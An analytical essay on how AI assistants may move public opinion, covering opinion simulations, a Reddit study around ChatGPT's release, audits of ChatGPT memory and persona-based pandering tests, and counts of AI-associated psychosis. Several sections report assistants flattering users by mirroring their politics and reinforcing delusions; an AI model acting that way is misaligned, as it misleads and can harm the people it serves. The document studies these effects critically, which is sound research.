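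The pattern among extreme personas still casts some doubt on the Financial Times's conclusion, because people near the ends of the scale contribute most to the spread. If assistants mirror them more than they mirror moderates, using one average for mirroring will overstate the convergence. *AI Pandering* also uses model personas, but it depends less on them because its claims are only about the assistants. Assistants may mirror users less on real accounts. In the Algorithms+Elections Project's *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), 160 American users asked election questions from their own accounts, and turning memory on moved the answers only 0.10 SD towards the user's party.

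### Expert opinion and groupthink

The simulation quantified an argument the philosopher Dan Williams had made a few weeks earlier in his essay *How AI Will Reshape Public Opinion*. Williams argues that social media shifted influence from experts to the public. *Can AI save the integrity of our news systems?* (Roper, 2026) quotes his central claim that language models are "a technocratising force" that returns influence to expert opinion.

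Hvylya reports that Williams believes social media helped populists mainly by exposing voters to widespread views that elites had kept out of the media, and by making it easier to organise around those views. Assistants are patient and draw on expert knowledge, and their makers have a commercial reason to keep them accurate. Williams thinks people often reject experts because being corrected by one feels like being talked down to, and that an assistant can pass on the same opinion without threatening a person's status. In the linear model, this means an assistant gives everyone much the same answer and has a higher w than a human expert would.

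There is some evidence against the part about status. In the experiments by Cheng and colleagues, telling participants that a reply came from a human did not significantly change their ratings. But those replies dealt with personal quarrels, where nobody was speaking as an expert.

Expert opinion also isn't always moderate. Suppose most experts strongly oppose rent caps, and every assistant answers 15. With a weight of 0.2, Ana moves from 10 to 11, Ben from 40 to 35, Clara from 60 to 51 and Dev from 90 to 75. The SD falls by a fifth, as Williams would predict, but the city's average drops from 50 to 43 and Ben becomes more extreme. The Financial Times described the assistants' stances as both moderate and expert-aligned, but a stance on a question like this one could not be both.

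Whether assistants will stay close to expert opinion depends partly on who pays for them. Kotran (2026), in *Is AI a moderating our information landscape?*, argues that developers build mainly for businesses, such as law firms and banks, which need accurate answers. Brady and Finkel, in *Social media polarized us. AI is about to make it worse*, reply to the Financial Times that a free product funded by advertising makes money by capturing attention. A simulation of today's assistants can't show which argument is right, because the disagreement is about how companies will change the product.

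Williams accepts that experts are often biased and wrong, and that assistants may reduce the diversity of opinion, but thinks assistants still compare well with the sources people would otherwise use. The historian Stephen Mihm is more worried about the loss of diversity. In *AI may reverse political polarization. Don't get excited yet* (2026), he compares assistants to American television news of the 1950s and 1960s, when a few networks gave most people the same information. He calls the result "a digital Walter Cronkite", after the CBS newsreader whom much of the country trusted. That kind of news limited polarization but also marginalized dissenting views. Mihm fears that assistants, which have a bias towards conventional wisdom, could likewise produce a consensus that amounts to groupthink.

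Mihm's evidence that assistants moderate people is weaker than it looks. He cites a study in the Journal of Computer-Mediated Communication, apparently the one by Hruschka and Appel, whose chatbots had instructions to oppose each participant's most extreme position. The comparison with Cronkite is also a little loose if Grok really does pull users to the centre-right while its competitors pull them to the centre-left. Neither point affects the worry that, if assistants share an error, their users will tend to move towards it together, leaving fewer people who hold the view that would have corrected it.

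A fixed weight, which moves everyone the same fraction of the way toward the assistant's answer, is a poor tool for studying the loss of unusual opinions. If everyone on a 0-to-100 scale hears 50 and moves a fifth of the way toward it, nobody can end up below 10 or above 90. The formula therefore eliminates the most extreme opinions in a single step, whereas real people who hold them may ignore the assistant.

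### A checklist for simulations

A simulation is cheap and can cover more assistants and topics than any experiment with people. These four checks help show how far to trust a simulation.

1. Does it match a human panel? The researchers should give the same messages to real people and to their simulated counterparts, then compare opening positions, the average shift and how much shifts vary. They also need to know how well two groups of people match each other. Proma and colleagues split their human sample in half at random and found that the halves differed far less from each other than the models did from the people. *Should you use LLMs to simulate opinions?* (2025) proposes three simpler tests to run first, two of which need only the model's own output. They revealed several failures in the common method of giving a model a backstory. In a simulation like the Financial Times's, the researchers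 should also check that assistants answer the personas as they answer real users.

2. Does the conclusion survive other weights? Results for 0.02, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 would cover most of the range discussed above. If only the size of the change varies, the researchers can report a direction with some confidence and a range for the size. If they let a model decide how far users move, they should try several models and prompts instead.

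3. Can the weight differ between users? Suppose everyone in a city with an SD of 25 hears an answer of 50, which is also the city's average position. If all users move a fifth of the way, the SD falls to 20. If one user in five adopts the answer completely and the others ignore it, the average weight is still 0.2, but the SD falls only to 22.4 and four fifths of the hardliners stay where they were. The weight should also be allowed to vary with a person's starting position and with how settled her view is.

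4. Does it report certainty? The 80/20 formula produces only positions. In Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment, people became surer of their choices as those choices became more alike, so a simulated city could look calmer while its residents grew harder to persuade. Asking a persona how sure it feels is easy, but the answer needs the same comparison with real people as its position does.

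## How to read forum data and audits of real accounts

Forum comments and ChatGPT accounts come from real people, which is an advantage over simulations, but neither records beliefs directly. Forum data show what people choose to publish, and audits show what an assistant writes. Clara could publish a comment on the rent cap that ChatGPT wrote for her and that is more forceful than her own view. She could also receive a slanted answer and ignore it.

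### What the Reddit study compared

Wang and colleagues studied r/politics, Reddit's largest political forum, around ChatGPT's release on 30 November 2022. They didn't know which commenters used ChatGPT, so they measured how comments changed from the three months before the release to the three months after, and subtracted the change over the same months a year earlier. This method, called difference-in-differences, removes changes that happen every winter. It works only if comments would have changed by the same amount in both winters without ChatGPT.

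The sample contained almost 6.9 million posts and comments by 334,002 authors, all of whom had commented at least once between 1 June and 1 December 2021. To measure political position, the researchers listed phrases that each party favoured in Congress in 2021. Republicans, for example, tend to say "death tax" where Democrats say "estate tax". The researchers scored each comment from −1 (liberal) to +1 (conservative) and used each author's average score from June to December 2021 to classify the author as liberal-leaning, neutral or conservative-leaning.

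Comments by liberal-leaning authors shifted 0.0030 towards the liberal end after the release, compared with the year before, and comments by conservative-leaning authors shifted 0.0026 towards the conservative end. The gap between the two groups grew by 0.0056, which is less than 0.3 per cent of the scale. Wang and colleagues describe the shift as large enough to move a median comment into the most extreme 30 per cent on its side. Both descriptions can be right if most scores are very close to zero, presumably because most comments contain few of the listed phrases. But the percentile is weak evidence of how far anyone's views moved.

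### Which of the two years moved

A difference between the changes in two years can come from either year, but adding up the published coefficients gives each year's change separately. "Occasional" authors here are the roughly nine in ten who wrote no more than about 20 comments between June and December 2021.

| | Change in comparison year (2021–22) | Change in release year (2022–23) | Difference |
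|---|---|---|---|
| Slant, liberal-leaning authors | +0.0029 | −0.0001 | −0.0030 |
| Slant, conservative-leaning authors | −0.0029 | −0.0003 | +0.0026 |
| Gap between the two groups | −0.0058 | −0.0002 | +0.0056 |
| Slant, occasional liberal-leaning authors | +0.0084 | +0.0002 | −0.0082 |
| Slant, occasional conservative-leaning authors | −0.0073 | −0.0001 | +0.0072 |
| Words per comment, occasional liberal-leaning authors | −3.2 | −0.2 | +3.1 |

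The finding that liberals and conservatives "moved apart" comes almost entirely from the winter before ChatGPT arrived, when they moved towards each other. In the winter when it arrived, they hardly moved, so "moved apart" here means that they did not converge again.

One possible reason is that opinion on the forum narrows every winter and ChatGPT prevented this. Another is regression to the mean. The researchers sorted authors into groups by their comments from June to December 2021. The "before" period of the comparison year, September to November 2021, lies inside that window, so comments from those months were used both to assign authors to groups and to set each group's starting point.

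Suppose every author's true position is 0 and each comment scores +0.02 or −0.02 by chance. Someone who wrote a single comment in October 2021 counts as liberal if it scored −0.02, so the liberals' average for that autumn is −0.02. Their comments over the winter average 0, so they seem to have moved right, and the conservatives seem to have moved left by the same amount. A year later, both groups average 0 in autumn and in winter. Subtracting the first year's change from the second's makes it look as if ChatGPT moved each group 0.02 further from the centre, although nobody's position changed.

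This explanation fits several other details. If it is right, the effect should be largest among occasional authors, whose averages depend most on chance, and it was about four times as large for them as for active authors. The effect should be small among authors near the centre, and it was. It should also appear suddenly, because the sorting window closed on 1 December 2021, one day after the date used in place of the release date in the comparison year. Wang and colleagues found little trend before the release and an immediate shift after it, which would normally be good evidence of a causal effect.

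Regression to the mean could also explain the change in comment length, which the paper treats as a sign of AI use. A long comment is more likely than a short one to contain a listed phrase. Occasional authors whom the paper placed in a political camp would therefore have written unusually long comments during the window and shorter ones afterwards.

The researchers also moved the release date back by a year and found no polarization. If they sorted authors in the same way, regression to the mean would make the sides appear to converge in that test, so the result doesn't rule it out. Sorting authors only by their comments from June to August 2021 would be a better check. Until someone does this, regression to the mean is probably the more likely explanation, and the study is weak evidence that ChatGPT drove the two sides apart.

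### AI-written comments and echoed phrases

Wang and colleagues trace the divergence to comments that ChatGPT wrote. Replies that an AI-text detector classified as AI-written leaned the same way as the comment they answered, largely regardless of the politics of the person who posted them. Human replies stayed closer to neutral. AI replies would then reinforce shared views among people on the same side and moderate views between opponents.

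This differs from the sycophancy in the chatbot experiments, where the assistant sides with its user. If Clara asks ChatGPT for a reply to an opponent of the rent cap, a reply that echoes the opponent's comment leans towards the opponent. The measure may also count repetition as agreement. A reply that says "the death tax affects very few families" uses a Republican phrase to make a Democratic point, and a phrase count would score it as conservative.

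There also seems to be too little AI text to explain the shift. Among occasional authors, the average probability that a comment was human-written fell by about 0.01 relative to the comparison year. If one comment in a hundred changed from human to AI, those comments would have to be 0.7 to 0.8 points more partisan, on a scale from −1 to +1, to produce shifts of 0.0072 and 0.0082. The detector may have missed most of the AI text. Wang and colleagues cite a 2019 OpenAI report for the detector, published three years before ChatGPT, but they also cite later evaluations that found it fairly accurate in ChatGPT's early months.

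Even if AI-written comments became more partisan, the people who post them may not have. Someone who used to write "I'm not sure this is fair" might now paste in three polished paragraphs without having changed her mind. Posting them might persuade her or her readers, but only asking them about their views separately could show that.

### Calmer comments and other events

The fall in hostility is better supported than the growth in distance, because it happened in the release year. Hostility scores fell by 0.004 to 0.005 in all four groups (active and occasional authors on each side), while in the comparison year they changed less or not at all. It is less clear that ChatGPT caused the fall. Relative to the comparison year, hostility fell about three times as much among active authors as among occasional ones, but active authors showed the fewest signs of using AI, and their comments looked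 slightly more human than before.

The end of an election campaign is a plausible alternative explanation. The United States held midterm elections on 8 November 2022, so most of the "before" period was during the campaign and all of the "after" period followed it. The comparison year had no midterms, so subtracting it can't remove their effect. Wang and colleagues tested a release date three weeks earlier, close to election day, and found no polarization, but that result concerns slant rather than hostility. They also suggest that a rightward move three weeks after the release reflects a congressional committee's referral of Donald Trump for prosecution. If so, news can affect these scores.

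A change in who posts can also look like a change of mind. The researchers dealt with part of this problem by tracking changes only within each author's own comments, so their estimate doesn't move just because moderates leave and hardliners stay. But the estimate can't describe the forum as a whole. They left out everyone who first commented after 1 December 2021, so an influx of extreme newcomers would widen the spread of comments on r/politics without affecting the result. People who only read the forum never appear in the data.

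Prolific authors also count for more. In the main analysis, someone with 300 comments has 300 times the weight of someone with one. The researchers repeated the analysis with one average per author per day and got slightly larger effects, but this still gives a daily commenter far more weight than a monthly one.

The phrase measure gives some reason for caution. It attributes 3.5 million of the forum's comments to conservative-leaning authors and 2.2 million to liberal-leaning ones, although r/politics has a reputation for leaning left. Wang and colleagues note that a conservative-leaning author is not necessarily a Republican. The measure may partly reflect which subjects people discuss and whose words they are arguing with.

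### An audit of people's own ChatGPT accounts

In an audit of an assistant, researchers send it a fixed set of questions and compare the answers. Between 31 October and 3 November 2026, just before the US midterms, Princeton's Algorithms+Elections Project ran an audit through the accounts of 160 ChatGPT users in Texas, Ohio, Michigan, Iowa and Maine. Participants first described their politics to the researchers, who did not share this with ChatGPT. They then installed a browser extension that sent ChatGPT questions about where Senate candidates stood, how tariffs had affected the country, whom to vote for and what had happened at local rallies.

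The extension asked each question twice with ChatGPT's memory on and twice with it off. Memory carries information from earlier conversations into new ones. ChatGPT infers demographic details about its users and retains their opinions and preferences (Karadal and Keküllüoğlu, 2025). The repetition was necessary because ChatGPT rarely gives the same answer twice, so answers with and without memory would differ somewhat by chance. Two language models, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, rated every answer from −3 (favours the Democratic side) to +3 (favours the Republican side) without access to the memory setting.

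An answer with memory differed in slant from one without by 0.12 SD more than two answers without memory differed from each other. With memory on, answers shifted towards the user's own party by an average of 0.10 SD, or about 0.08 points on the seven-point scale. The judges found that ChatGPT gave an outright recommendation in only 2 of 576 answers to requests for voting advice. The slant seems to have come from what the answers emphasized, since tone and sources barely changed. Answers with memory were 3 per cent shorter and cited government websites slightly less often, according to an excerpt that Nieman Lab quoted from the Algorithms+Elections Project.

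The researchers warn that these results are preliminary and may change. The audit covered only what ChatGPT wrote, so it can't show whether the slant changed anyone's opinion or vote. A shift of 0.08 points in an answer would probably change opinions by much less.

We can roughly estimate how much memory adds to the mirroring coefficient, b. If memory moves Democrats' answers 0.08 points one way and Republicans' 0.08 points the other, the two groups get answers about 0.16 points further apart. If their own views are 3 points apart on the same scale (an assumed figure), memory adds about 0.05 to b. Total mirroring could be larger, because ChatGPT can often see a user's full name and approximate location even with memory off. In ordinary use, a person's wording also reveals something about her views, but everybody in the audit asked the same carefully worded questions.

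### Audits with invented users

Most audits simulate their users. *AI Pandering* used a DeepSeek model to play five political characters, from a right-wing populist to an anti-establishment left activist, each in three tones of voice. Each character had instructions to persuade the assistant over several turns, then end the conversation with one codeword if it had succeeded or another if it thought it never would. Depending on character and tone, they reported success in 50 to 98 per cent of conversations.

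So the character itself judged whether the assistant agreed. Some of this agreement may also not have been pandering, because an assistant could accept some of the characters' beliefs from anyone. For example, the populist believed in the right to question official medical claims, and the mainstream liberal believed in leaving vaccine safety to medical professionals and regulators. To measure pandering, we would need to know how often the assistant endorses the same statements when a user from the other side makes them.

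The factual questions at the end of each conversation avoid this problem because their wording was the same for every character. When asked whether many illegal immigrants had voted in the 2020 presidential election, ChatGPT explicitly said no to the most conservative character about 60 to 70 per cent of the time, and to the centrist and liberal characters over 85 per cent. Its other answers to conservatives typically mentioned "concerns" before reporting that investigations had found no evidence, so the emphasis changed more than the facts. The amount of mirroring also depended on the question. When asked whether vaccines do more harm than good, ChatGPT said no to practically everyone.

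*Artificial intelligence acts as an ‘ideological chameleon’ and may deepen political polarization* (La Banca, 2026) describes a study of 21 models at the State University of Campinas in Brazil that also found differences between topics. The researchers asked the models about Brazilian political issues with no information about the user, with a left-wing user and with a right-wing user. All 21 models shifted towards the user's stated politics. The shifts were larger on public safety and the economy than on corruption, justice and democratic institutions.

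With no information about the user, 20 of the 21 models were left of the midpoint, some only slightly, and Grok 4.1 was to the right. The Campinas team used a "chameleon index" to measure how much each model shifted. It was lowest for Llama 3.1 8B and highest for Gemma 3 27B and GPT-5 Nano. The team fears that the shifts create echo chambers, but this is a prediction, because the study did not test users.

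### Why real and invented users get different answers

The Princeton audit suggests slight mirroring, while the persona audits suggest a lot of it. The results differ partly because they use different units: a 0.10 SD shift in slant can't be compared directly with a 90 per cent success rate. But there are also good reasons to expect real differences.

Invented users usually signal their politics much more clearly than real users do. A prompt that says "this user is right-wing" leaves nothing to infer, while a real account may contain two years of recipes and spreadsheet formulas. *AI Pandering* acknowledges that its characters express their views more clearly and consistently than most people do, and calls its estimates a ceiling. Real partisans also don't always agree with their party. If a Republican has told ChatGPT that she supports a rent cap, an answer that mirrors her view would count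 as evidence against mirroring by party.

*From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) tested how much a plain label matters by giving AI agents invented memories about the user. Across six models, a memory that the user was a Republican moved the first three sources in an answer to the right by 0.12 points, which is like replacing one left-leaning source with a right-leaning one in about every fifth answer. The shift was statistically significant for only two of the six models. A memory that the user was a college professor or a real estate broker had no significant effect. Real accounts often contain clues like occupation, which may be why the Princeton team found little change in sources.

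A Democratic label moved sources left by 0.035 points compared with no memory, which was not significant, and by 0.05 points compared with an irrelevant memory, which was significant. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* suggests that the sources had less room to move left because they already leaned that way.

A character that argues for several rounds and demands agreement also puts far more pressure on an assistant than a person who asks a single question does. *AI Pandering* found that the assistant's wording became a little more similar to the character's as a conversation went on. Its results may be a fair guide to what happens when people argue with an assistant, but not when they look up a candidate's position.

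*AI Pandering* also analysed 7,674 real political conversations from WildChat, a public collection of chats with ChatGPT. It scored both sides' wording using 60 pairs of partisan terms, such as "illegal immigrant" and "undocumented worker". When the user's score rose by one unit, the chatbot's rose by 0.32. This is similar to a mirroring coefficient, but it measures vocabulary, so an assistant that repeats a user's term to avoid confusion and then disagrees with her would still raise the figure.

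Many returning WildChat users switched between mostly conservative and mostly liberal terms from one chat to the next. They may have been testing the chatbot, but people's word choice may also be a poor guide to their politics. This is a problem for the Reddit study too, because it sorted some authors based on only a few comments.

Finally, a small average can hide large shifts for a few people. Suppose ChatGPT would move its answer by 0.8 points for anyone whose party it knew, but only one account in ten reveals the user's party. The average shift would be 0.08 points, about what the Princeton audit found, yet one user in ten would get noticeably slanted answers. The Princeton researchers could check this by comparing accounts with many political conversations to accounts with none.

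### Strong answers that average to a moderate total

Averaging over issues can mislead as much as averaging over people. In *Large Language Models are often politically extreme, usually ideologically inconsistent*, Aldahoul, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) had 31 models vote on bills from Congress, decide Supreme Court cases and answer 46 policy questions from a survey of 60,000 American voters. The models fell between the two parties' legislators on the main partisan dimension, but they looked clearly liberal compared with voters, and most were closest to people who call themselves strong Democrats. Whether a model counts as moderate therefore depends partly on whom researchers compare it with.

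What these studies find also depends on whether they look at issues separately. Mistral Nemo was strongly liberal on healthcare, immigration and abortion but strongly conservative on gun control and policing. Many voters also mix strong liberal and conservative views, and they look moderate in surveys because their opinions cancel out.

Suppose an assistant answers 90 on the rent cap and 10 on cutting the police budget, where 100 is the left-wing end of both scales, so its average is 50. If the city's average is also 50 on both issues and everyone moves a fifth of the way towards the assistant's answers, average support rises to 58 for the rent cap and falls to 42 for cutting the police budget. The spread of opinion on each issue also falls by a fifth. A survey that published only the combined left–right score would show no change, because that score stays at 50. For the same reason, a claim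 that assistants are moderate across many topics, such as the one based on the Financial Times simulation, needs a breakdown by topic.

The models had to answer each survey question with a single word, such as "support" or "oppose", so an "extreme" score doesn't show that a model leans strongly to one side. A model that leans mildly left on every healthcare question would get the most liberal score possible on that issue. The researchers also told the models to pretend to be an American voter, which ordinary users rarely do.

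Aldahoul and colleagues then tested whether such answers affect people's stated views. They asked 1,500 participants about four policies each and, for each policy, randomly decided whether to provide a chatbot they had found to express strong views on that issue. The chatbot had no instructions to persuade anyone, and about two thirds of the messages to it were requests for information. After a chat, participants were about 5 percentage points more likely to give the model's answer than without one. They also spent a median of 225 seconds on the question, compared with 16 without a chatbot, so extra thought could explain some of the difference, although thinking alone would not obviously move people toward the model's answer.

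This experiment links answers to opinions, which the audits can't do, but we can't tell from the 5-point shift alone whether opinions converged. If agreement with the model rises from 60 to 65 per cent after chatting, the standard deviation of people's yes-or-no answers falls from 0.490 to 0.477, but if agreement rises from 40 to 45 per cent, it increases from 0.490 to 0.497.

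## How to account for different users and uneven use

The 5-point shift that Aldahoul and colleagues measured is an average over everyone in their experiment, as are most of the effects described so far. An average can hide shifts in opposite directions.

This seems to have happened with the more sycophantic chatbot in Conlon and Schwardmann's experiment. Overall, it shrank the gap between people with opposite leanings by only 0.033 SD. But the gap shrank by 0.121 SD among the 834 participants who use AI for personal advice and grew by 0.075 SD among the other 676. The two groups probably do differ (p = 0.002, so chance alone would produce a difference this large in about two of every thousand experiments). It is less certain that the gap grew in the second group, because the margin of error, about 0.09 SD, is larger than the estimated increase.

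If the sample had included only people who ask AI for personal advice, the same chatbot would have appeared to make choices more similar. An average effect therefore depends on the mix of people studied, and we have to adjust it before applying it to a different mix.

### Reweighting a result to a whole population

If we know the effect in each group, we can multiply it by that group's share of the population we care about and add the results. Researchers call this reweighting. It works for the gap between two sides as long as each group splits between them in about the same proportions.

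With the baseline chatbot, the gap shrank by 0.287 SD among the 1,029 participants who use AI tools at least weekly, but by only 0.066 SD among the other 481. The weekly users made up 68 per cent of the sample, so the average is:

0.68 × (−0.287) + 0.32 × (−0.066) = −0.216

This is the experiment's main result. Now take a population in which 25 per cent of people use assistants frequently, 25 per cent use them occasionally and 50 per cent never do. If the non-users don't change, the average is:

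0.25 × (−0.287) + 0.25 × (−0.066) + 0.50 × 0 = −0.088

The gap shrinks by about 0.09 SD, less than half as much as in the experiment.

Those shares are close to the American ones. *Americans and AI 2026* (Gottfried, Bishop and colleagues, 2026) reports on a Pew Research Center survey of 5,119 US adults in February 2026, in which 24 per cent used a chatbot daily, 25 per cent used one less often and 51 per cent didn't use one. But the experiment counted anyone who used a chatbot at least weekly as a frequent user. Another 10 per cent of adults in the survey used one several times a week, so at least 34 per cent were frequent users by that definition. The remaining 15 per cent who used chatbots answered "less often", which could include once a week.

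| Population | At least weekly | Less than weekly | Never | Change in gap (SD) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The experiment's sample | 68% | 32% | – | −0.22 |
| Round numbers | 25% | 25% | 50% | −0.09 |
| Survey, "less often" counted as less than weekly | 34% | 15% | 51% | −0.11 |
| Survey, "less often" counted as weekly | 49% | 0% | 51% | −0.14 |

The ratio of weekly users to the rest is almost the same among American chatbot users (34 to 15) as it was in the experiment. So nearly all of the change from −0.22 to −0.11 comes from including the half of the population that doesn't use chatbots.

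These figures are illustrations, not estimates of how much assistants have changed American opinion. They are based on the assumption that every user has a short chat about every decision, but people consult assistants about only some decisions. Only 13 per cent of adults told Pew that they get news from chatbots. If only those adults asked about the rent cap, and all of them were weekly users, the gap would shrink by about 0.04 SD.

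Assuming zero effect on non-users is also a guess. Sixty per cent of adults read the AI summaries that appear above search results, so at least 11 per cent read AI answers without using a chatbot. Non-users also talk to people who use one. Reweighting by frequency of use doesn't correct for other differences between the participants and the population. Participants in the experiment were on average more than five years younger than US adults, and weekly users who take paid surveys may react differently from other weekly users.

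The SD needs more care than the gap, because a change among users can create a difference between users and non-users. Suppose half the city uses an assistant, and that users and non-users both start with an average of 50 and an SD of 25. If the users' SD falls to 22.5 and their average stays at 50, the city's SD falls to 23.8. If their average also rises to 60, the city's SD falls only to 24.3. A large enough shift in the users' average could widen the spread of opinion in the city, even though users agree with each other more than before.

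### How far to trust the split

Reweighting depends on accurate estimates of group effects, which are easy to get wrong. A researcher who divides a sample in enough ways will find groups that seem to differ by chance. Conlon and Schwardmann compared participants by three habits (weekly use, use for personal advice and use for work) for each of two chatbots. If none of these habits mattered and the six comparisons were independent, there would still be a 26 per cent chance of at least one "significant" difference at the usual 5 per cent level.

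The Bonferroni correction, a simple safeguard, divides 5 per cent by the number of comparisons, which gives a threshold of 0.0083 here. Two differences meet it, one by frequency of use with the baseline chatbot (p = 0.001) and one by use for personal advice with the more sycophantic chatbot (p = 0.002). After adjustment for differences between people and tasks, the p-values rise to 0.024 and 0.011, and neither difference meets the threshold. Conlon and Schwardmann preregistered their categories of tasks, committing to them in advance, but they don't say they did the same for the splits by AI use. I would treat both differences as unconfirmed but worth testing in a new experiment.

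Most of the other comparisons gave null results. Frequency of use made no detectable difference with the more sycophantic chatbot, and use for personal advice made none with the baseline one. With the baseline chatbot, use for work made a significant difference only before adjustment. None of the six task categories made a significant difference with either chatbot. Cheng and colleagues likewise found little sign that the effects of validation depended on personal traits.

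These comparisons are also imprecise. With the baseline chatbot, the gap shrank by 0.246 SD among people who use AI for personal advice and by 0.176 SD among the rest. The margin of error on that 0.07 SD difference is about 0.13, so the true difference could be zero or nearly three times the estimate.

Frequent users may have converged more because they give an assistant's advice more weight (a higher w). This fits the results better than Conlon and Schwardmann's suggestion that experienced users know how much slant to expect and correct for it. In their model, such correction would make frequent users converge more than others by the same amount whichever chatbot they used. The difference was 0.22 SD with the baseline chatbot but only 0.03 with the more sycophantic one, with a margin of error of about 0.14. A higher w magnifies whatever effect the advice has, so it makes little difference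 when the advice has almost none. Weekly users also rated the chats 0.43 SD more useful than other participants did.

### A narrower spread with more people at the extremes

Group averages can also miss a small minority who react very differently from everyone else. Suppose positions follow a normal distribution, or bell curve. After using an assistant, 95 per cent of people end up at 0.9 times their original distance from the centre, and the other 5 per cent at 1.5 times theirs. The new variance, as a share of the old one, is:

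0.95 × 0.9² + 0.05 × 1.5² = 0.882

The SD therefore falls to 0.939 of its original value, or by about 6 per cent. Here is what happens to the number of people far from the centre:

| Distance from the centre, in original SDs | People per million before | People per million after |
|---|---|---|
| More than 2 | 45,500 | 34,100 |
| More than 3 | 2,700 | 3,090 |
| More than 4 | 63 | 391 |

The number of fairly extreme people falls by a quarter, while the number of very extreme people rises about sixfold. Almost all of the 391 very extreme people come from the 5 per cent who moved outwards. A survey as large as Pew's would include an average of two people beyond four SDs, up from 0.3, so it could easily miss the change. If the question used a scale from 0 to 100 and the SD were 25, the survey would miss the change entirely, because four SDs from the middle is off the scale.

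The example assumes that positions have no upper or lower limit, that both groups start with the same bell curve and that everyone's position within a group changes by the same factor. The result at the extremes depends heavily on these assumptions. If only 0.5 per cent of people moved outwards, the number beyond four SDs would fall to about 47 per million, and at about 0.7 per cent it would not change. If the people who moved outwards already held unusual views, the number would rise by more than in the table. We therefore can't infer from a falling SD that extreme cases are becoming rarer.

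### Counting rare severe cases

The most serious reports concern people whose delusions seem to have grown in conversation with a chatbot. *An Echo Chamber of One* (Au Yeung, Morrin and colleagues, 2026) describes the evidence so far as media reports, individual case reports and early observational data. Most reported cases began with ordinary use, and the chatbot then gradually affirmed and amplified unusual beliefs. Common themes are a spiritual awakening, a conscious or godlike AI, and a romance that the user believes is mutual.

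Au Yeung and colleagues use the term "AI-associated psychosis" because nobody has established that chatbots cause the psychosis. Sycophancy is a plausible mechanism, and they cite a test with simulated users in which every model reinforced delusions to some degree. But someone who is becoming unwell may also talk to a chatbot more, and some users would have developed psychosis anyway.

The best-known figures come from OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT. Raicu reports that in October 2025 the company estimated that about 0.07 per cent of users active in a given week, and 0.01 per cent of messages, showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. With 800 million weekly users, 0.07 per cent is about 560,000 people. OpenAI called the figures rough estimates, according to The Decoder, and Au Yeung and colleagues note that nobody outside the company has validated them.

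The two rates are compatible because they have different denominators. If the affected users sent as many messages as everyone else, about one in seven of their messages would show such signs. We can't work out from either rate how many people are affected over a year. In a stable group of users, the yearly figure would still be 0.07 per cent if the same people showed signs every week, but about 3.6 per cent if they were different people each week. We also can't tell how many of these cases ChatGPT contributed to without a comparison group of similar people who don't use chatbots.

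Anthropic has published a more detailed study of its own assistant, Claude. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) examined 1.5 million Claude.ai conversations from one week in December 2025 for "disempowerment", which they define as a conversation leaving someone with false beliefs about reality, value judgments that aren't really their own, or actions that don't fit their values. They mainly rated the potential for these outcomes, because a transcript seldom shows what happened to the user.

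| What the classifier looked for | Share of conversations | Roughly |
|---|---|---|
| Severe potential to distort beliefs about reality, such as confirming a delusion | 0.076% | 1 in 1,300 |
| Signs that a user had adopted a distorted belief | 0.048% | 1 in 2,100 |
| Signs that a user had acted against her own values, such as regret over a message Claude drafted | 0.018% | 1 in 5,600 |
| Signs of severe vulnerability in the user, such as an acute crisis | about 0.3% | 1 in 300 |

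We can't divide the second figure by the first to get the share of dangerous conversations that did harm, because the researchers also looked for adopted beliefs in conversations with moderate potential.

These are rates per conversation, and converting them to rates per person requires knowing how the cases are distributed among users. Among people who have ten conversations a week, about 22 per cent would show signs of having adopted a distorted belief within a year if each conversation carried the same independent 0.048 per cent risk. If instead all the cases came from a few people whose every conversation showed such signs, the figure would be 0.048 per cent. Sharma and colleagues did not follow users across conversations, so their data can't narrow this range.

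Classification errors matter more when what is being counted is rare. One Claude model screened the conversations, and a stronger one rated those that passed. Over 95 per cent of the stronger model's ratings were within one level of a human's, but there are only four levels (none, mild, moderate and severe), so a "moderate" conversation rated "severe" still counts as a match. If the two models together wrongly rated one ordinary conversation in 2,000 as severe, those errors would make up about two thirds of the 0.076 per cent rated severe. Ruling out such a low error rate would require a validation set of many thousands of conversations.

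The study also missed some cases. Its screening step discarded roughly a tenth of the relevant conversations, and people who come to regret following Claude's advice may never return to say so. Sharma and colleagues think their figures for actual harm are probably a lower bound. The missed cases support that view, but false alarms could offset some of them. The study gives good evidence that such conversations happen, but only a rough idea of how often.

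Opinion scales also don't measure delusions well. A scale of support for rent caps can't record someone's belief that her neighbours are spying on her, so researchers have to count such cases separately.

### Who asks which assistant about what

These rates vary widely with the subject of the conversation. Sharma and colleagues found moderate or severe potential for disempowerment in about 8 per cent of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, and in about 5 per cent of conversations about society and culture or about health. In software development, which accounted for about 40 per cent of conversations, the rate was below 1 per cent. A companion app whose assistant behaved exactly like Claude would have an overall rate of 6.6 per cent if four fifths of its conversations were about relationships, with a rate of 8 per cent, and the rest had a rate of 1 per cent.

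The mix of topics can also change over time. In a separate sample of over 500,000 conversations that users had rated, the rate of moderate or severe potential rose between late 2024 and late 2025. High-risk topics became more common, but the rate also rose within those topics, so the changing mix can't explain the whole increase. A change in which users rate their conversations might explain the rest.

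Researchers usually choose the topic in an experiment. Conlon and Schwardmann's participants said which tasks they would rather discuss, but not whether they would have consulted an assistant at all. There was no sign that people preferred to discuss the tasks where the more sycophantic chatbot did least to narrow the gap between choices, and the same was true of the baseline chatbot. With the more sycophantic chatbot, the gap shrank by 0.125 SD in tasks people wanted to discuss and by 0.005 SD in tasks they didn't, a difference that could be due to chance.

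People choose products as well as topics. Pew found that 44 per cent of US adults use ChatGPT, 24 per cent Gemini, 8 per cent Grok and 6 per cent Claude, so the Anthropic study describes an assistant that few Americans use. The shares for the seven products in the survey add up to 116 per cent, but only 49 per cent of adults use any chatbot, so the typical user uses more than one. A simulation that gives each person a single assistant, matched to their party, will overstate how separate the products' audiences are.

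Users' choice of product can have the same effect as mirroring, even if no assistant adapts to its users. Suppose supporters of the rent cap average 75 and opponents average 25. If everyone uses the same assistant and moves a fifth of the way towards its answer, the gap between the two sides falls from 50 to 40. If supporters instead use an assistant that always answers 60 and opponents use one that always answers 40, the gap falls only to 44, as it would if everyone used one assistant with a mirroring coefficient of 0.4. An audit that tested each product separately would find no mirroring.

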